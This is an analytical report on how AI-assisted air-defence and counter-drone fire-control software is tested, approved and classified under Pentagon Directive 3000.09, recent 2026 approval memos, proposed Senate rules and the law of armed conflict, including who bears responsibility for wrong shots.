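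An encounter counts only if the software could plausibly make the mistake in it. For a system that attacks aircraft, an encounter with a friendly jet whose transponder has failed is a relevant trial. Testers learn little about whether the system would attack that jet from an encounter with a distant crow.

Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high. At that rate per sortie, Patriot would have shot down 41 coalition aircraft in 2003 instead of two. Its actual rate was roughly 1 in 20,000, and testers would need about 60,000 encounters without an error to show that a system's rate is below that.

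If each update counts as a new system, the test starts again every time. A developer who releases a new version every 30 days would need 100 relevant encounters a day to finish testing one version before the next arrives. No live-fire programme could provide that many, so testers have to use simulation, recordings and evidence from earlier versions.

### What simulation and recordings can add

Simulation allows tests that would be too dangerous or expensive to fly. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says a simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible because it could present dense groups of threats that testers could not reproduce in the open air. A counter-drone simulator could likewise put an airliner behind a swarm of drones without endangering anyone.

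Simulation results depend on which cases the designers included. Suppose 1 in 200 aircraft near a site has a failed transponder, and the software would wrongly attack half of those aircraft. If the simulation contains none of them, a million simulated encounters could produce no errors, even though the real error rate from this cause alone would be 1 in 400. More runs of the same simulation would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not reveal these errors.

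Recordings contain real birds, clutter and sensor faults. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same recording and easily find every label that changed. But a recording contains only what the old system observed, so if the new software would have turned the camera towards a different object, no image of that object exists. A newly connected radar has no archive of recordings.

Replaying the same recordings many times can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If testers replay 100 flights 30 times each with different noise, they get 3,000 results, but if errors depend mainly on the flight, those results are worth only about 100 independent trials. If no errors occur, testers can conclude that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, not below 0.1 per cent.

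Testers can make a simulation more credible by comparing its predictions with live results. Accreditation, the US military's formal decision that a simulation is good enough for a particular use, has been difficult to obtain for some of the Army's newest air defences.

### What independent testers found

The Army began new operational tests of IBCS, the network that lets Patriot launchers use other radars, in June 2025. Faults in the simulation meant to supply a realistic attack had delayed the start. The programme could not correct all of them, so DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, postponed its judgement of the system's effectiveness until at least early 2026, when the Army was due to finish a retest. The office had recommended better simulation tools in each of its three previous annual reports.

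The manufacturer's record looks much stronger. ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025) reports that IBCS had succeeded in 32 of 32 flight tests since 2015. If all 32 tested the same system under similar conditions, they would support a success rate of at least 91 per cent. However, the first live firing with the production hardware that the Army is now deploying took place in August 2025. If only that firing counted, the minimum supported rate would fall to 5 per cent. The earlier tests deserve some weight, but how much depends on what has changed since.

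The Army had more trouble with IFPC Increment 2, a launcher that uses IBCS to protect fixed sites. Testers planned to simulate many engagements in trials from July to November 2024, but the missile simulation was not accredited and failed to simulate a flight for most of the launches the crew ordered. This left two live missile tests as the evidence of effectiveness, and the Army cancelled another live test against several targets. Even if both tests succeeded, they would support only the claim that the launcher succeeds at least 22 per cent of the time.

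DOT&E concluded that soldiers could defeat some of the threats the launcher was designed for, but that the Army needed more live tests, including some against several threats at once. The Army nevertheless sent prototypes to South Korea in fiscal year 2025. It also had not settled on a final configuration, so the version it fields may differ from the one it tested.

On the Navy's Aegis ships, testing overlaps with the release of new software versions. The Navy plans six versions within a single build. In March 2025, testers were still examining one version on the cruiser USS Chosin while DOT&E published an early report on a later one and the Navy prepared test plans for two more. Exercises on the Chosin revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network that shares radar tracks between ships, but mechanical and electrical problems on board cut the tests short.

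Across all the military systems it evaluated in fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 cases, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason for the shortfalls was that the tested system did not represent the one in service. The proportions were similar to those of the previous nine years, so the recent push for faster updates did not create the problem.

There is less public evidence on civilian counter-drone systems. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reports that 62 per cent of detection technologies and 33 per cent of technologies for stopping drones completed a test programme at five US airports. These figures measure only completion, and the FAA was still analysing how well the technologies performed. According to GAO, the FAA said in March 2026 that understanding how these systems affect safety was critical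 and that it had research under way.

### The approval rules of 2026

The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, introduced common test guidelines in March 2026, shortly after the two laser incidents in Texas. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the guidelines set baseline criteria for "repeatable" tests. The task force later released the full unclassified version, according to the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria*. Common criteria let one base use another's results, provided both run the same version of the software.

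In September, the Pentagon introduced rules for software written with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews as hand-written code. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software.

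Reviewers can catch a faulty formula by reading code, but they can learn little from it about how a retrained classifier will behave. The rules partly address this by requiring performance benchmarks for each AI capability before deployment and continued monitoring afterwards. How useful the rules are for fire control will depend on whether the benchmarks include friendly and civilian aircraft.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then set out to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, describes a memo dated 28 September that told reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) gives its main terms:

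| Step | New rule |
|---|---|
| Denial of a request | The reviewer records the reason and sends it to the task force |
| No decision within 30 days | The requester notifies the secretary's office |
| Cybersecurity approval | A single process should take days or weeks instead of months for tested systems |
| Legal review | Lawyers generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need |
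| Weapons safety review | No repeat for the same system, configuration and use, unless a "material change" creates a new risk |

A corrected copy followed on 5 November, mainly changing which lawyers handle completed legal reviews. In it, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

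### Speed against review

Supporters of faster approval have good evidence that some delay serves no purpose. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the complexity of approval packages "differs drastically by service", which made counter-drone systems hard to deploy (Unmanned Airspace). Repeating a safety review of an identical system at a second base is unlikely to reveal much. Much of the memo concerns approvals for radio frequencies and cybersecurity, which officials could speed up without reducing tests of what the software attacks.

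The harm from delaying a software update depends on how often a site is attacked. If 30 drones attack a front-line base each month and an update would raise the share stopped from 60 to 80 per cent, each month of delay lets six more drones through. At a base in the United States, where drones intrude more often than they attack, the same delay may mean missing chances to stop surveillance but few or no extra strikes. That base is also more likely to have civilian aircraft nearby, so a faulty update could do more harm there.

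The main difficulty is the phrase "material change". Under the memo, a new risk is the reason for another safety review, but reviewers may not know whether a retrained classifier creates such a risk until somebody tests it. The services were more cautious in testing the AIM-9X missile, which the IFPC launcher fires. When the manufacturer moved existing missile software onto new electronics, testers still planned separate trials. By the time of DOT&E's report, these trials included one live firing and four flights with the missile attached to an aircraft.

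The Pentagon could define a material change by its effects. Before each release, testers would run the old and new versions on the same recordings. Any new sensor, changed threshold or object that only the new version treated as a target would trigger a review, but a change to a menu's colour would not. The comparison would miss objects absent from the recordings, but reviewers would not have to guess the risk in advance.

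The reported terms require officials to explain to the task force why they refuse a request, but not why they approve one. This could discourage justified objections as well as useless ones. The memo does not authorise compromises to public safety, and federal agencies agreed in November to counter drones without compromising civilian safety, according to *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026). Reviewers still need time and staff to apply those principles. After a restructuring in 2025, DOT&E had too few staff to observe one major test of military medical software.

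Speed and review conflict less if officials approve an update in stages. The memo allows interim and conditional approvals, so a base could run a new classifier beside the old one for 30 days without connecting it to a weapon. If 100 friendly or civilian aircraft and drones passed each day, the base would record 3,000 encounters, and engineers could examine every object that the new version would have attacked. These encounters would provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, because many would involve the same aircraft on the same routes. They would also show little about how well the new version stops hostile drones, so the developers would still need live-fire trials before allowing it to fire in service.

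## When fire-control software counts as an autonomous weapon

How much review an update needs depends partly on whether the system counts as an autonomous weapon. In the United States, the main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Because it is a policy rather than a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

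### The three categories

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

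A system can still count as semi-autonomous if its software finds, tracks and identifies objects, ranks them and times the shot, provided the operator keeps control over which of them to attack. An interceptor that finds its target only after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if crews use it so that the chosen target is the only one its seeker is likely to encounter. The category depends on how the designers intend the system to work, not on how often it hits the wrong object.

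A specific target group has to be a discrete set, such as one particular flight of aircraft, rather than a general class, such as one model of aircraft. If an operator selects the ten drones now on the screen and lets the software shoot them in any order, the system is semi-autonomous. If the operator selects "all drones" and the software also attacks an eleventh that appears a minute later, the system is autonomous because the software chose that target itself.

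### One counter-drone system in three modes

Suppose a base has a radar, a camera, a classifier, assignment software and a gun.

| Mode | What happens when a drone arrives | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The software proposes a track, and the gun fires only if the operator selects it | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto | The software selects the drone and fires unless the operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
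| Unattended | The software selects the drone and fires with nobody able to stop it | Autonomous, without supervision |

The equipment and the classifier are the same in every row, so changing one setting changes the system's category. For this reason, the directive treats a system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous for the purpose of senior review. The base's system would count as an autonomous weapon even if its crew always used approval mode.

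Senior review means that two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system before formal development and again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that its design accounts for risks to objects it is not meant to attack. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the review.

A system with only the approval and veto modes would probably need no senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that attack equipment, not people, to stop time-critical or saturation attacks. The system must be defending a staffed installation, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. The exemption would not cover the unattended mode or the defense of an unstaffed fuel depot. A separate exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. If the base replaced its gun with a jammer, even the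 unattended mode might not need senior review.

Exempt systems must still go through testing and legal review, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But they skip the further review by three senior officials from outside the programme. This matters because the exemption depends on what a system is intended to attack. A new missile defence with the broad criteria that Patriot had in 2003 could qualify, since its designers would intend it to attack only missiles. The three officials would then not check whether a descending Tornado jet also met those criteria.

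The exemption is easiest to defend for a warship at sea, where the crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile and few civilians are nearby. The directive does not distinguish between that case and a base beside a busy airport, where the exemption is harder to defend.

### What the directive leaves open

The Pentagon has never defined an "appropriate level" of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive for leaving unclear what the phrase means and who decides. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level varies with the weapon and its surroundings.

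The directive does not ban any particular weapon either, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) when the current version came out. It defines a class of weapons that attack without further input from an operator and sets out how officials may approve them. It does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive one "has always been in the loop".

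An approved system needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the approval no longer covers it. It is as hard to judge whether a retrained classifier has changed that much as whether it counts as a "material change" under the September counter-drone memo.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through the process. A GAO survey about the Pentagon's separate guidelines on responsible AI gives some reason for doubt. GAO questioned officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after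 deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

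The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". An engineer who corrects a classifier the day after it causes a wrong shot has taken corrective action. The 2023 definition of operator supervision is stricter because it requires the operator to be able to end the engagement before the damage is done. If the Pentagon replaced the 2023 test with the memorandum's, a system could count as controlled even if nobody could stop an individual shot.

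The 90 days ended on 3 September. Searches of news coverage up to early December found no revised directive, so the 2023 version remains the latest known public text. The Pentagon may have completed a revision without publishing it. Meanwhile, it is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by October 2027.

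Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions a week after Trump signed the order. He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and "targeting recommendations" from AI that supports human decisions. The last category matters because software that only makes recommendations can still contribute to a wrong shot, as the Patriot cases suggest. Gallego also asked how the Pentagon would stop an adversary from manipulating a system into attacking friends or civilians. If an adversary caused one such incident in a country that hosts American bases, the host government might restrict those bases.

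Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS interviewed the senator about a week after the letter.

### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress could limit what the Pentagon is free to rewrite. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes provisions that the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses in a central repository.

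The records and the repository would fill gaps. Lattice's entity service provides no history, and a SAPIENT task message has no dedicated field for the person who approved it. The repository of near misses would also give testers evidence about rare errors, which they could not get from any affordable live trial. But the committee would give much of the oversight to DOT&E, the test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

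The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic U.S. senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill would turn part of the directive into law, but it is looser than the directive in one respect.

| Supervised defences against time-critical or saturation attacks | 2023 directive | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from senior review | Yes | Yes |
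| Exemption limited to defending staffed bases and crewed vehicles | Yes | No |
| General rules on human judgment still apply | Yes | No, apart from a ban on lethal force without it |
| Testing rules still apply | Yes | Not the bill's own |

For systems that need review, an approval under the bill would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A developer who released a new version every 30 days would release about 36 in that time. The bill separately requires testing after changes, but officials would again have to judge what counts as similar.

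The bill would also let the Pentagon use a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, if a review found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. This allows for the possibility that a distracted operator makes a system worse. Air-defence records do not yet provide the comparison between people and software needed to prove that.

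The House committee's version required the Pentagon to update the directive, considering many of the same issues, but left more of the detail to the department. When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass the full Congress.

### Is the software itself the weapon?

Debates about autonomous weapons usually concern things that fly or explode. In a software-defined system, the gun may be decades old, while the program that commands it changes every month. An argument for treating that program as the weapon runs as follows:

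1. A system is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator.
2. Selecting a target happens where the system classifies objects, ranks them and pairs them with weapons.
3. Software does all of this.
4. An operator's approval is not intervention if it cannot change the outcome.

If all four premises are true, a program that commands weapons can be an autonomous weapon even when a person presses the button for every shot.

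The first premise is close to the Pentagon's definition. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, stresses that this definition concerns what a system does, not what it is made of. The usual objection is that the definition covers defences that have been in service for decades, such as Phalanx and Patriot in their automatic modes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s.

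This objection is a good argument against banning everything that meets the definition, but a weak one against the definition itself. The Pentagon already counts supervised defences as autonomous and exempts many of them from senior review. Long use also doesn't show that such weapons are safe, since a Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 after about two decades in service.

The second premise is more doubtful, because nominating a target is different from selecting it. An adviser who gives a commander a list of three targets has not ordered an attack on any of them. The directive draws the same distinction by allowing semi-autonomous systems to identify, rank and cue targets. However, it defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target" or group "for engagement". Software that displays "A to track 2" has arguably selected a target under this definition before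 the operator does anything.

Nomination affects missed attackers and wrong shots differently. If the software tracks 50 objects and shows the operator only the three it ranks highest, the operator cannot choose any of the other 47. The software alone has ruled those out, which may let an attacker through. A wrong shot at one of the three still needs the operator's approval, so nomination amounts to selection there only if the operator approves without exercising real judgment. For wrong shots, the second premise therefore depends on the fourth.

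People also do part of what the third premise assigns to software, because they set the thresholds, the values of the protected sites and the zones where a gun may not fire. These choices can determine which drone the software attacks, but they do not make the system semi-autonomous under the directive. A commander who permits fire at any fast object over the sea has chosen a class of targets, not a specific group. The choices matter more for deciding who is responsible.

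### When approval counts as intervention

The fourth premise relies on a poor test, "cannot change the outcome". We can see why by comparing three ways of working for the operator in the earlier example, who reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

| Operator | Wrong shots prevented | Right shots blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 5% at random | 1 | 49 |
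| Rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones | 10 | 49 |

The operator who rejects shots at random changes 50 outcomes without exercising any judgment. A better test is whether the operator rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The last operator rejects wrong ones at ten times the rate, so a human check is not always a formality. Commanders could measure this difference by planting known errors in exercises and comparing the two rejection rates.

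A veto can also give an operator real control. An operator who watches two slow drones approach over several minutes may have time to check both and stop the system if one is friendly, but may have time to check only a few of ten fast ones. Whether approval or a veto gives real control therefore depends on the workload, the evidence on the screen and the crew's training.

This makes the fourth premise hard to use in a regulation. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute but no evidence against the label on their screen, so their approval could hardly have improved the outcome. It might have done so if the aircraft's transponder and the headquarters link had been working. The same battery in the same mode would therefore be autonomous in one engagement and semi-autonomous in the next, and officials who approve a weapon before it enters service cannot classify it engagement by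 engagement.

They could instead count a system as semi-autonomous only if, under the heaviest attack it is meant to face, the operator has time to check each target independently at least once and a source of information for doing so. A system that did not meet these conditions would go to senior review as an autonomous weapon, whatever its makers called the mode. A button for approving shots is not enough to prove that fire-control software isn't an autonomous weapon, though it does not follow that all such software is one.

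### A wider definition or a clearer one

Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands munitions. They also urge the military to start experimenting now, because Russia is already learning from autonomous drones in Ukraine. They do not intend the wider definition to slow such systems down.

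The current definition may already cover fire-control software. The directive applies to weapon systems, which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as a weapon together with the related equipment it needs to work. A program that a gun cannot fire without is hard to exclude. The CSIS proposal would be more useful for settling what officials should review. If one platform commands 50 effectors and engineers can connect another effector within hours, officials who review each one separately may miss a change in the program that commands them all.

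The same paper also describes its scope more broadly, as any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include a fusion program that merges two tracks, and perhaps a weather model that a planner consults before a strike. A rule this broad would do little to help reviewers decide what to examine first.

Just Security's July 2026 article keeps the existing categories and asks the Pentagon to clarify two points. The first is how narrowly a specific target group must be defined. For example, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. The second is how to categorize AI agents that plan operations and advise commanders but do not fire weapons.

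For counter-drone defence, the first clarification would help most. An operator might approve an attack on ten drones, which then split up and fly behind buildings. If the software loses custody of four and later finds four similar drones, the operator's selection may no longer cover them. The Pentagon could settle this with a rule that the selection of a target lapses when the software loses custody of it. Compliance with that rule would be easier to test than whether a program is an "agent".

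Companies also need to know how "fully autonomous weapon" is defined. In early 2026, according to Liang, the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in such weapons, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures. A model that ranks tracks for an operator does not count as a fully autonomous weapon under the directive, but it might under the broadest CSIS wording.

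### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict applies to weapons of every category. Its main rules on attacks are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts many of its basic rules as customary law.

Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that it is not. They must also refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A "weapons free" order, which permits fire at unidentified aircraft, is hard to reconcile with these rules where airliners are flying.

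How much a crew can feasibly check depends on its time and equipment. A crew with nine seconds may lawfully check less than a crew with two minutes. But commanders choose some of those constraints in advance. If they could have connected a civil radar feed and did not, they partly caused the crew's lack of information.

The third requirement is a weapons review. Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Directive 3000.09 has a similar rule that also covers modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The legal review of a retrained classifier needs test results, because the answer depends on how often the classifier mislabels civilian aircraft and in what conditions.

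All of this is easier when the target is a drone, because nobody is on board. A hostile military drone is a lawful target and cannot surrender. If a system mistakes one hostile drone for another, the error usually breaks no law.

A weapon designed only for uncrewed targets can still kill people. Suppose one shot in 10,000 hits an airliner and kills all 150 people on board. Every 1,000 shots at drones would then kill an average of 15 people. Bullets, debris and failed interceptors can also fall on people below. Some drones are themselves civilian objects, such as those delivering medical supplies or filming for a news crew.

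The rules are stricter outside armed conflict, where an airport that wants to stop a drone, for example, cannot rely on the laws of war. Police and border agencies work under domestic and human-rights law, and the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, considers existing law insufficient and called in 2021 for new binding rules. It defines autonomous weapons broadly, as weapons that a person activates but that then trigger their own strikes when their sensors detect something matching a general "target profile". Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were such a profile.

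The organisation recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on situations where civilians are present, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene.

A counter-drone gun in veto mode would mostly fall into the last group. A ship's gun that crews switch on briefly in open sea could meet all of those limits. A gun beside a civil airport might not meet the limit on civilians, even though its target is only a drone. The ban on unpredictable weapons could also apply if developers retrained a classifier so often that nobody could predict what the weapon would attack.

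Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2025, the convention's expert group discussed a draft that described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technological components. Software connected to a launcher would fit that description, so it would not need a new category.

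The UN secretary-general wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, but the expert group works by consensus, so a few states can block a result most others want. Just Security reports that the talks had not met their core goals by July 2026, partly because states disagree over definitions. The group's work was due to go to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026.

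Even with an agreed definition, it would be hard to verify whether a weapon met it. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters with a Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that had no data link to an operator at the time. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. Inspectors who examined the gun in the three-mode example would also be unable to tell from the hardware which mode its crew had used.

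### Who answers for a wrong shot

The defence official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility for any AI tool with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". That is right, because nobody can punish a program, but it does not settle which person in the chain is to blame.

| Where the error began | Who could have prevented it | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
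| Target criteria too broad | Whoever wrote and approved them | Versions, settings and approvals |
| Radar misaligned | The crew or their supervisors | Alignment checks |
| Automatic mode on near civil traffic | The commander who allowed it | Mode changes and orders |
| Clear contrary evidence ignored | The operator | What the screen displayed |
| Faulty update | The developer and whoever released it | Test results and release approval |

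Criminal law covers few of these cases. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but an honest mistake about the target generally is not. Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about. That doctrine is hard to apply to software because a program cannot commit a crime. Military discipline can also punish carelessness, but US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. The people who set the missile criteria were far from the launcher and may have written them years earlier.

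States are held responsible more readily than individuals, because a government is responsible for what its armed forces do whether or not a court convicts anyone. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Compensating families does not by itself correct the display or procedure that contributed to the error.

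American courts, at least, have protected manufacturers well. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because US law bars suits over combat activities in wartime. A company whose classifier mislabels an airliner during a war could expect similar protection.

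The June memorandum may make responsibility easier to trace. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces this for fire control, an official will have approved every significant update. The memorandum's accountability clause would not apply to that official, because it concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy and does not mention mistaken shots.
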